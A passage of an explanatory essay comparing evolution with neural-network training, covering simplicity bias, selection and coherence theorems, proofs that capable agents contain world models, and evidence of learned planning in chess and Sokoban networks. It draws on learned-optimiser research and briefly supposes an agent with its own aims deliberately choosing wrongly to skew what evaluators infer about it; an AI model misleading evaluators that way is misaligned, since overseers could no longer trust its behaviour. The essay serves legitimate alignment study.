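Evolution can maintain several designs at once. Plants, the insects that eat them and the birds that eat the insects can all persist because they get their energy from different sources. When the RNA in droplets evolved parasites, the full-length chains and the parasites both persisted. Gradient descent, by contrast, usually adjusts a single network, which must handle the whole mixture of tasks.

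An invented example shows how much this can change the result. Suppose an island produces 100 units of food a day, 90 in the open and 10 hidden where only planners can find them. A simple animal needs 1 unit a day, and a planner needs 2 because of its larger brain. Planners can't compete for the food in the open, since simple animals need half as much. The island then supports 90 simple animals and 5 planners, so about 95 per cent of its animals do not plan.

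Now suppose engineers train one network on questions of which 90 per cent are easy and 10 per cent need planning. Once it has mastered the easy ones, nearly all of its remaining loss comes from the hard ones. Any change that helps with those lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the network towards solving them. If the network is large enough and can learn planning in small steps, training could produce a single network with a rule of thumb for easy questions and a planner for hard ones, whereas the same mixture of problems on the island produces mostly simple animals.

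The planners on the island also had to spend energy on their brains. Most training has no comparable penalty for using more parameters. Engineers decide the number of parameters in advance, and a network that leaves half of them idle takes just as long to run as one that uses them all. The RNA in Spiegelman's test tube shrank because shorter chains copied faster, but ordinary training doesn't favor smaller networks in this way. Some methods add a small penalty for large parameter values, which discourages parts of the network that do nothing to lower the loss.

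The contrast is less clear if we look at the whole AI industry instead of one training run. Companies keep small, cheap models for routine work and large ones for harder work, so models have niches too. Some networks also train on tasks that change. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, much as predators and prey can improve in response to each other.

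### Typing programs at random

Selection can act only on variants that arise, and some kinds arise far more often than others. The usual illustration is a monkey typing at random on a keyboard with 50 keys. Its chance of typing any particular text of 1,000 characters is 1 in 50¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 1,699 digits, whether the text is "01" repeated 500 times or a jumble.

The odds change if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times. The monkey's chance of typing it is 1 in 50²¹, or about 1 in 10³⁶, which is tiny but far greater than its chance of typing the 1,000 digits directly. Most jumbles have no such shortcut, because even the shortest program that prints one has to contain nearly the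 whole jumble.

Genes are more like a computer program than the text it prints, because a mutation changes instructions that development then turns into a body. Suppose a genome has 20 positions that can each be 0 or 1. If a shape requires particular values at 8 positions and the other 12 don't matter, then 2¹² = 4,096 genomes produce it. Only 4 genomes produce a shape that requires particular values at 18 positions. Random mutation will produce the first shape about a thousand times as often as the second.

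The general rule puts an upper limit on how common a complicated output can be:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

Here P(p) is the chance that a random input, such as a random genome, produces the output p. K(p), the Kolmogorov complexity of p, is the length of its shortest description. The numbers a and b depend on how the system turns inputs into outputs, but not on p.

Roughly, the rule holds because a common output of a simple system has a short description. Suppose an output appears once in every 1,024 random inputs. At most 1,024 outputs can be that common, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. We can therefore identify this output by describing the system and giving the output's place in a list ordered from most to least common. Ten binary digits are enough to identify one of 1,024 places. If the system's own rules are short, the whole description is short, so an output with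 no short description can't be common.

This also explains two conditions on the rule. The system must be simple compared with its outputs, or explaining how it works would use up the savings. The rule is also only an upper limit, so a simple output may still be rare, though random inputs usually give outputs whose probability is close to the limit.

No procedure can calculate K(p) exactly in every case, so researchers use substitutes, such as how far a computer can compress the output. For shapes assembled from tiles, Johnston and colleagues count the different kinds of sticky edge needed. Under their illustrative limit, with a = 0.75 and b = 0, a shape that needs 4 kinds of edge has a probability of at most 2⁻³ (1 in 8), and one that needs 20 has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁵ (1 in 32,768).

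### Symmetrical shapes and common molecules

The tile shapes come from an experiment that separates what selection favours from what mutation supplies. Each genome was a string of 384 binary digits that described up to 16 kinds of square tile, including which edges stick together. The computer put down one tile and let others attach until no more could fit. Johnston and colleagues gave the highest fitness to shapes made of exactly 16 tiles and let populations of 100 genomes mutate and reproduce.

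The 13,079,255 possible shapes with 16 tiles were all equally fit. Only 17 look the same after a quarter turn, including 5 that also have all the mirror symmetries of a square. These 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over in the evolving populations, more than 200,000 times their share of the possible shapes.

Selection explains why the winners had 16 tiles but not why so many were symmetrical. Symmetrical shapes were common because mutations produced them more often. If a shape looks the same after a quarter turn, the genome can use one set of instructions four times, so fewer of its digits have to take particular values. Johnston and colleagues also drew 100 million genomes at random, without selection. A shape's frequency in this sample closely predicted how often it won when populations evolved.

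Real molecules show a similar pattern. Many proteins work in clusters, and Johnston and colleagues examined 34,287 of these clusters. Those made of six proteins were far more symmetrical than would be expected from the full range of possible six-part arrangements. The relation between simplicity and frequency was also very close to that of the tiles, though the researchers think this is partly luck, since real proteins are not square.

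RNA provides more detailed evidence. A chain of RNA folds back on itself, and researchers can predict from its sequence which units will pair up. A chain of 30 units has about 3 million possible folding patterns, but a database of useful natural RNAs contained only 17,603 of them. The most common patterns in the database tended to be simple, and a pattern's frequency there correlated with how often random sequences produce it, with a correlation of 0.71. For chains of 100 units, sorted into broader types of shape, the correlation was 0.92.

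Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, report that chains of 126 units have a trillion possible broad shapes, of which 68 are known from nature, and that all 68 are among the 96 that random sequences produce most often. Selection still mattered, because a random sequence with the right shape would probably not do the molecule's job. But the shapes that arise easily seem to have been enough for the jobs these molecules do.

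This bias can outweigh a difference in fitness. Martin and colleagues studied biomorphs, branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins invented to demonstrate natural selection. Nine whole numbers determine each figure, and the researchers examined all 46,118,408 combinations within a fixed range. Simple figures came from far more combinations than complex ones. In simulations where a population could evolve either of two improved figures, the one that mutations produced more often could take over first even if the other was fitter.

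As a rough example, suppose variant A appears every 10 generations and raises fitness by 5 per cent, while variant B appears every 10,000 generations and raises it by 10 per cent. Most new mutations, even useful ones, die out by chance. A useful mutation's probability of taking over is about twice its fitness advantage, or 10 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. The first A to take over will appear after about 100 generations on average and the first such B after about 50,000, so A will come first in all but about one case in 500.

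B may still replace A later, so the bias should be strongest early on. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues predict that early forms will be simpler than later ones, because rare variants take longer to appear. They cite evidence from mammal teeth and the leaves of flowering plants. They also accept that selection can favour asymmetry when it is useful, for example in brains.

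The bias may be weak for traits that depend on many genes, such as height. Populations usually already vary a lot in these traits, so selection can change them without a rare mutation.

### Random networks and trained networks

We can also treat a neural network's parameters as the input in the rule above, and the function it computes as the output. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested whether networks with random parameters mostly compute simple functions.

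The researchers used a small network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible input patterns, and a function assigns a yes or no to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can compute almost all of them. If all functions were equally likely, they could draw billions of random networks and never see the same function twice.

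Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled as many as 10 billion random networks, and some functions came up again and again. The curve that fits their results implies that the most common function appears about once in every 89 networks and is about 10³⁹ times as probable as the least common. Every highly probable function was simple, meaning that a computer could greatly compress its list of 128 answers. The results were similar when the team measured simplicity by the length of the shortest logical formula for the function.

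This could explain why networks do well on examples they have not seen. Suppose the small network has learned the right answers to 64 of the 128 patterns. About 18 billion billion (2⁶⁴) functions agree with all of these answers, and they cover every possible combination of answers to the other 64 patterns. If each function were equally likely to be picked, the one picked would get about half the unseen patterns wrong on average. If simple functions are much more likely, and the correct function is simple too, the network has a good chance of getting most of the unseen patterns right. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on more complex functions, it made more mistakes on unseen patterns.

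Trained parameters differ from random ones, however, so Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent is about equally likely to reach any parameter setting that fits the training data. They describe this assumption as informal. One reason to accept it is that simple functions take up much more of the space of possible settings than complex ones, so almost any search is more likely to find them.

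According to Johnston and colleagues, Mingard and colleagues later compared random sampling with training and found that the functions common among random networks are about as likely to appear after stochastic gradient descent. Networks trained without gradients also do well on new examples, and Valle Pérez and colleagues cite studies in which plain and stochastic gradient descent differed by at most a few percentage points. These results suggest that the bias comes mainly from how networks are built, and much less from how they are trained. If so, training a network by mutation and selection would give it much the same bias.

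Despite the bias, a network can learn a complicated function if it is trained enough on complicated data. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave photographs random labels. Standard networks took not much longer to memorise these labels than to learn the real ones, even though a list of random labels has no short description. The bias matters most when several functions fit the data.

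How far the results extend is also uncertain. Counting every function is feasible only for tiny networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues looked at how a larger network classified 1,000 photographs, and again found that simpler ways of sorting them were more probable. But a modern language model is much larger and trains on a much more varied task, so we can't infer from these experiments how strong the bias is there. Different measures of simplicity also agree only roughly, and nobody knows which best captures the regularities of the real world.

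### Short descriptions and simple things

This bias affects which new variants appear, not which organisms are most numerous, so it does not explain why most organisms are bacteria. Bacteria are common because life began with small cells and because they reproduce quickly and need little. They also do not have short descriptions in the relevant sense. Even *Pelagibacter*, which has an unusually small genome, has about 1.3 million letters of DNA, a sequence that random typing would never produce.

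A short description can also produce something elaborate. Johnston and colleagues point out that relatively simple processes give lungs and blood vessels their branching structure. The finished organ has an enormous number of branches and need not be symmetrical. A bias towards short descriptions could therefore make some complex-looking organs easier to evolve.

The same is true of behaviour. A complete table of good moves in noughts and crosses would have thousands of entries, whereas a program that looks ahead and picks the best move needs only a few dozen lines. The planner is simpler than the table when measured by length, but it has to do much more calculation for each move, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Johnston and colleagues say it is an open question how the bias changes when the shortest instructions take a long time to run. A network with a fixed number of layers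 can do only so much calculation before it answers, so even a short program may not fit into it if it needs too many steps.

A simple function does not have to come from a simple goal. In mazes where every door is red, an agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things compute the same function. Which goal has the shorter description depends on what the network can already recognise. "Red" may have a short description in a network that detects colours in its first layer, and "door" may have one in a network that has learned a lot about buildings. Predicting an AI's goals from their simplicity, or by counting the possible goals, therefore requires evidence about how networks represent goals. Experiments on tiles, RNA and random networks do not provide that evidence.

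## What must an agent contain in order to perform well?

Researchers have proved that in simple environments, an agent that can reach many different multi-step goals must contain a world model. An agent that only has to do one thing may not need one. The proofs depend on how well an agent performs and not on how it came about, so they apply equally to animals and trained networks.

### Selection theorems

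In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a programme to find proofs of this kind. A selection theorem describes what agents will be like if some process selects them for doing well across a broad class of environments. It might describe an agent's parts (such as goals and a world model), what passes between them, or how they correspond to the physical system. Wentworth suggests starting from observations, such as the fact that animals that stay in one place don't usually evolve brains, and asking whether a general theorem explains them.

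Most existing results show only that agents without a certain property do worse than some alternative. As Wentworth notes in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), we can expect selection to produce the property only if the better alternative is available and the process can find it. The operation EQU, for example, never evolved in half of the Avida populations, though it would have been very valuable. Selection theorems therefore mostly describe what highly capable agents are like, and provide little information about how often such agents arise.

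The Kelly criterion, one of the results on Wentworth's list, does deal with selection directly. If gamblers stake all their money on every race, those who split it among the horses in proportion to each one's chance of winning end up with nearly all the money. The same mathematics favoured probability matching in Brennan and Lo's model. The theorem does not give any gambler a reason to want this result.

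### Coherence arguments

The best-known selection theorems start from the idea that inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money. Suppose a diner prefers pasta to soup, salad to pasta, and soup to salad, and will pay a penny to swap her dish for one she prefers. She starts with soup and pays to swap it for pasta, then salad, then soup again. She has lost three pence, and the waiter can repeat this until her money runs out.

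Coherence theorems generalise the example. Under their assumptions, an agent that never accepts a needless loss behaves as if it had a utility function and chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

Wentworth points out that these theorems usually assume a resource that works like money, and an agent with no internal state that affects its choices. Consider a couple who move house only when both agree. He prefers their country house to any city flat, and she prefers any city flat to the country house. If they live in the country, they will stay there even if offered a large flat. If they live in a small flat, they will turn down the country house, but they will swap the small flat for the large one, which both prefer. No single utility function fits all three choices, yet nobody can exploit the couple, because every move they make benefits both. Wentworth thinks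 financial markets behave like a committee with the same rule, though he had proved this only for choices without probabilities.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to using coherence arguments to predict that advanced AI will pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument that maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains why any behaviour maximises some utility function. Whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above every other. For example, a diner who keeps paying a penny to have her plate changed might simply enjoy the change and think the price is fair.

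Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah. The *Comment* also argues that he missed a connection between coherence and goals, though it accepts that his argument is sound. The dispute is therefore less about his logic than about what can be added to it. Selection can add something because it depends on resources, and what counts as a resource doesn't depend on the agent's preferences. A bird that flies in circles between three trees burns energy that could have gone into eggs, even if it enjoys the flight. But a bird that follows a fixed route without comparing the trees avoids the same waste. So selection against waste is a reason to expect few circular preferences, but only a weak reason to expect planners.

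### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that any regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes the usual example, a thermostat that measures the fluctuating outdoor temperature and responds to it.

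In their proof, Conant and Ashby score a regulator by how predictable it makes the outcome. Suppose that on freezing days a thermostat sometimes runs the heater at full power, which brings the room to 20 degrees, and sometimes at half power, which brings it to 16. Using only one of these settings would make the room's temperature more predictable. The best regulator therefore always produces the same result in the same conditions, and the simplest way to do this is to have one fixed response to each outdoor temperature. Conant and Ashby call this fixed set of responses a model.

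The good regulator theorem uses a very weak notion of a model. Wentworth notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator would qualify even if it only copied its input to its output or did the same thing in every state. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly, and it counts a predictable outcome as success even when the outcome is bad, so a regulator that always keeps a room at 5 degrees gets a perfect score.

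Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives some information early and more later, and the later information determines which decision it faces. It must decide as well as possible while storing as little as possible in between. The possible decisions must also be varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states, given the early information, would change the best choice in at least one decision. Under these conditions, the regulator must store something equivalent to those probabilities.

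Suppose a farmer looks at the morning sky and judges the chance of rain. If his only decision is whether to cover his hay, and covering it is worthwhile whenever rain is more likely than not, he need only remember whether rain is more likely than not. If a neighbour might offer to insure the hay at any price, he must remember whether the chance was 60 per cent or 90. The thermostat makes the same decision every day, so it needs to store much less information.

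### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result that does not require the agent to be perfect or to economise on storage. The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. The agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and does not choose at random.

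The agent's goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and alert her. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, its chance of reaching any goal up to depth n is at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance.

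The proof uses goals that force the agent to reveal what it expects. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30 per cent of the time, and the door swings shut after each attempt. The robot must press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed the left button and the door opened at most r times, or if it pressed the right button and the door opened more than r times. The pushes are the same either way, so only the choice of button matters.

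| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

We give the robot this goal once for each value of r and note where it switches buttons. A perfect robot switches at r = 3 out of 10 pushes, so we estimate that the door opens 30 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough, because the robot would switch at the same place if the door opened anywhere between about 26 and 35 per cent of the time. With 100 pushes, a switch at r = 30 narrows the range to between 29.6 and 30.6 per cent. So a robot that does well on longer goals must respond to smaller differences in how often the door opens. If we repeat this procedure for every state, action and next state, we get a complete set of probabilities, which is a world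 model.

An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues show that the estimate satisfies:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event that happens half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points at depth 100 and 2.4 at depth 1,000. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has an error of at most 7.1 points at depth 1,000. For rare events, the limit can be too loose to be useful. If an event happens once in 1,000 tries, the limit at depth 1,000 and a 10 per cent failure rate is 0.15 percentage points, which is more than the event's probability of 0.1 per cent, so an agent could achieve that failure rate while treating the event as impossible.

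Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on longer and longer records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

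This requirement doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose an agent wants coffee from its next press of a vending machine with two buttons. It needs to know only which button is more likely to deliver, so it makes the same choice whether the buttons work 90 and 50 per cent of the time or 2 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out even rough probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect at such one-step goals. In the door example, by contrast, the robot had to compare the door with a number, r, and longer goals allowed these numbers to be more finely spaced.

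The theorem shows that the agent contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle the agent could be a table that lists the right action for every goal and situation, but such tables quickly become impractical. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the number of possible goals grows very rapidly with depth. With two states, two actions and goals that each offer two sequences of five steps, there are already more than a trillion. Any agent of reasonable size that handles all of them must work out its actions from something more compact. A world model with a planner is an obvious candidate, though the theorem does not rule out others.

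Cifuentes also found a simpler set of revealing goals. The robot chooses between a run of openings and a run of failures. If the door opens 30 per cent of the time, it should bet on one opening (30 per cent) over four failures in a row (24 per cent), but on three failures in a row (34 per cent) over one opening. From these two choices alone, we can tell that the door opens between about 28 and 32 per cent of the time.

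### Average scores and random choices

Real agents do badly at some tasks, and many of them choose partly at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the argument to such agents by starting from a single bet with two options. An agent that sometimes picks the worse option falls short of the best possible score by:

shortfall = chance of picking the worse option × (difference between the success chances ÷ the better chance)

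Suppose the two options succeed with chances of 0.75 and 0.25. Picking the worse option lowers the chance of success by 0.5, which is two-thirds of the best possible 0.75. An agent that falls 5 per cent short of the best possible score therefore picks the worse option 0.05 ÷ (2/3) = 7.5 per cent of the time. Its score is 0.925 × 0.75 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.7125, which is 95 per cent of 0.75.

A good score is much less informative when the options are nearly equal. If two options have chances of success of 0.52 and 0.48, an agent could pick the worse one 65 per cent of the time and still score only 5 per cent below the best possible. Nayebi's results therefore depend on the agent facing enough bets with a clear right answer.

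Nayebi then applies this to goals like those with the sticky door, assuming only that the agent's average shortfall is small. The agent's choices again yield a world model, but the guarantee is weaker. With 10,000 attempts per goal and an average shortfall of 1 per cent, the average error is at most about 3.2 percentage points in one version of the limit. The shortfall accounts for 1.5 of these, and longer goals do not reduce that part. This makes sense because an agent with a good average could know almost everything about 99 doors and nothing about the hundredth.

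Cifuentes also allows random choices, but still requires the agent to do fairly well on every goal. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

### When the agent cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it can't see the whole state. Cifuentes proves that their result still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random until it has made all the required attempts. It only has to know which of the two outcomes is more likely, and it may never find out that it succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow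 success counted for less. It does fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes, since an agent that can't tell any states apart could then be perfect without knowing anything about the world.

Nayebi instead has the agent bet on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to a certain observation, such as seeing a red wall after two left turns. If the agent does well on average, it must usually bet correctly when one outcome is clearly more likely. But bets at even odds do not reveal exact probabilities, because the agent should bet on the red wall whether its chance is 60 or 90 per cent.

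Nayebi recovers the probability by letting the agent choose between the red wall and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5, 15, 25 per cent, up to 95. An agent that gives the red wall a 70 per cent chance will choose it over the first seven lotteries but not the last three, so the share of lotteries it turns down, 7 out of 10, matches its probability. The neighbour's insurance offers to the farmer worked the same way.

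An agent with a limited view also needs a memory. Suppose a rat reaches a junction that always looks the same. If it came from a lit room, there is a 75 per cent chance that the food is on the left. If it came from a dark room, there is the same chance that the food is on the right. A rat that forgets where it came from must act the same in both cases, so on average it goes the wrong way half the time. By the formula above, its shortfall is at least a third. Any rat with a smaller shortfall must remember something about the room.

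The same reasoning applies to lasting conditions. If the right choice depends on whether food is scarce, a successful agent has to keep track of scarcity. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to the functional building blocks of emotion, but does not claim that an agent with them feels anything.

### What good performance leaves open

According to Nayebi, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. If the food at the junction were always on the left, a rat could choose perfectly without remembering the room. Two agents that do almost perfectly on the same bets and store nothing unnecessary must make the same distinctions in memory, though they may encode them differently. Agents selected on different tasks need not share these distinctions, because their tasks may test different ones.

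Good performance also doesn't require knowledge of counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Suppose half of patients recover if they are given a drug, and half recover if they aren't. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure half the patients and harm the other half. A doctor who decides once per patient whether to treat will see the same recovery rates in both cases, and knowing which case is true wouldn't help more of her patients recover. Nayebi proves that an agent can be perfect on all his tests in a fully visible environment without containing this information.

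Adapting to a changed environment can also take more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier result, in which Richens and Tom Everitt proved that agents able to cope with enough changes to their environment must have learned a causal model. For example, an agent could predict the readings of two linked dials perfectly without knowing which one drives the other, but it would need to know this to predict the readings after somebody broke one of the dials.

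Finally, these proofs don't establish what the agent wants. In all of them, someone else supplies the goal, and the agent's choices reveal what it expects to happen. A robot that knows exactly how often the door opens could use that knowledge to let people out or to keep them in. The procedure also relies on the agent trying to reach whatever goal it is given. An agent with its own aims might press the wrong button on purpose, which would make the estimate wrong.

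### Why a bacterium needs so little

*E. coli* is good at finding food without a map of its surroundings, which is consistent with the theorems. At every moment it faces much the same choice between swimming on and changing direction. It needs some memory of the last few moments to tell whether the concentration of food is rising or falling. But it never has to return to a place it passed an hour ago or visit three places in a particular order, so it loses nothing by having no record of where they are.

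By contrast, a household robot might have to carry out any series of errands its owner thinks of. The owner might want the keys from the kitchen and then the post, or the post first unless it is raining. If the robot does well at long errands of every kind, its choices must reflect how doors, stairs and weather behave, whether or not its designers gave it a world model.

Most animals fall in between. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation could explain why abilities such as planning evolved, if a failed first attempt often meant death. An animal that had to get many such tasks right the first time would need a world model, even without special pressure from social life or unpredictable food. That is possible, but the theorem does not show that many animals face such varied tasks, or that those that do will evolve the world model they need. In Mugan and MacIver's simulated open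 water, prey that followed stored routes survived about as well as prey that planned.

A lineage can persist without becoming good at many things, as bacteria have, but a network that engineers score on a wide range of long tasks must become good at many things to score well.

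## What have trained networks been found to contain?

Researchers have found both planning and large collections of heuristics inside trained networks. A chess network and a network that solves box-pushing puzzles represent moves they have not yet made, and these representations influence what they do next. Language models, however, do some of their arithmetic with many partial rules. A network can also predict the orbits of planets accurately without learning Newton's law of gravity.

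### When training might produce a learned optimiser

In 2019 there was little evidence of this kind, so Hubinger and colleagues reasoned from theory. They expected learned optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, especially where the task was varied.

A network can respond well to a situation because training tuned its response in advance, or because it searches for a good response when the situation arises. Training has to spread its tuning over every situation, whereas a search can concentrate on the one at hand. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training will settle on the amount of search, x, that maximises:

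(P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the total effort available in training, and N is the number of situations that each need different behaviour. Building a network that can do an amount x of search in each situation takes f(x) of this effort, and the rest goes into tuning.

As an invented example, suppose training has 100 units of effort available, and a network that can do x units of search takes x² of those units to build.

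| Number of different situations | Best amount of search | Tuning per situation | Total per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With two situations, almost all of the network's competence comes from tuned heuristics, and with twenty, all of it comes from search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One assumption is that the situations have nothing in common, so a rule tuned for one is useless in the others.

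They also expected limits on a network's size and a bias towards short descriptions to favour search. A program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of the turns in one very long maze, so training on a single maze could in principle produce a general maze-solver. Memory also favours search because it gives a network more time to finish a calculation. A network that has to predict people might also learn how planning works and reuse the same mechanisms for its own choices.

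Other conditions favour heuristics. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. If engineers spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, training can do most of the problem-solving in advance. A penalty on running time also favours heuristics. Search may also be hard to develop in small steps, since a partial planner might be no better than none. The same obstacle kept the operation EQU from evolving in many of the Avida populations.

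A genome is too small to specify a whole brain, which favours compact solutions such as a general ability to search. This may be another reason why evolution produced planners, but it does not apply to gradient descent.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search written by its programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move, yet its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2600. It could have reached that level by recognising patterns or by working out what would happen after each move.

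Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of Leela did not. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player who looks ahead has to consider the rook move to h4 before moving the knight.

The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each square of the board, so the researchers could test the importance of a single square using a technique called activation patching. They altered a position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network on it. They then copied one square's activations from that run into a run on the original position. If the network stopped ranking the right move first, the activations they had replaced must have contained information it needed.

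In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The researchers compared this with the most important other square in each puzzle, leaving out the square where the first move lands and the one they had altered. Patching that square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

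Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. They blocked this path by setting to zero just one of the about 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's activations. It identified the square where the third move would land 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15 per cent of the time on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself. A probe can still find information that a network never uses, so the patching results are also needed as evidence that Leela uses it.

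Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on puzzles that it solved and that seemed to require look-ahead, so their results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. They also did not test whether it compares several lines of play, as a learned optimiser would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

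Look-ahead does not always determine the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences override the look-ahead on these puzzles. A network can evidently contain a planning process and still act on a heuristic.

Leela is also an unusual example of what training produces, because its developers trained this version on the results of searches by an earlier one. They did not program look-ahead into the network itself, but they trained it to match the output of a planner.

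### Plans in a box-pushing game

A network can also learn to plan when it has no planner to imitate. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes cannot be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no world model or search procedure, but it had a memory and did three rounds of internal calculation before each move. Hubinger and colleagues expected these conditions to help.

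Bush and colleagues trained simple probes on the network's activations. For every square, the probes predicted whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from the boxes to the targets. Probes that received only the layout of the board did much worse, so the network had already computed something about its future moves.

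To find out whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then added two patterns to its activations, one that the probe associated with never using the squares on the short route and one that it associated with starting along the long route.

| Plan that the researchers altered | Took the long route | Took it when the added patterns were random |
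|---|---|---|
| Where the player walks | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Where the player pushes a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Random patterns worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely. The patterns from the trained probes worked much more reliably in every layer.

The plans also improved when the network had extra time before acting. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the probes' readings predicted its later actions more accurately. Taufeeque and colleagues had already found that networks of this type perform better with extra time. Bush and colleagues examined copies of their network saved during the first 50 million moves of training and found that readable plans and the ability to benefit from extra time developed together.

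The network seems to build several routes at once, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples it starts on an obvious route, drops it when a wall is in the way, and finds a longer one. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that it evaluates its plans. That is plausible, but their evidence for it comes from individual examples, whereas they tested whether plans affect behaviour on 400 levels, 200 for each kind of plan.

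Researchers also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man. It is still unknown whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a typical environment. Sokoban is close to an ideal case for learning to plan, because its levels vary endlessly and many mistakes can't be undone.

Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. Bush and colleagues guessed that the plan would be stored square by square, which was reasonable because the network itself is laid out like a grid. Researchers looking for a plan for an essay would have no such layout to guide them. Bush and colleagues also assumed that the plan would correspond to fixed directions in the network's activations, so their probes would miss a plan stored in another form. Much research on language models relies on a similar assumption, which the essay *the strong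 feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls the linear representation hypothesis. Failing to find a plan is therefore only weak evidence that a network has none.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined individual neurons in language models and found that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". It classified one neuron, for example, under a rule for results between 4 and 6, and the answer that neuron promotes most strongly is 5. A bias towards short descriptions might have led us to expect the addition method that children learn instead, since it has a short description and works for numbers of any size.

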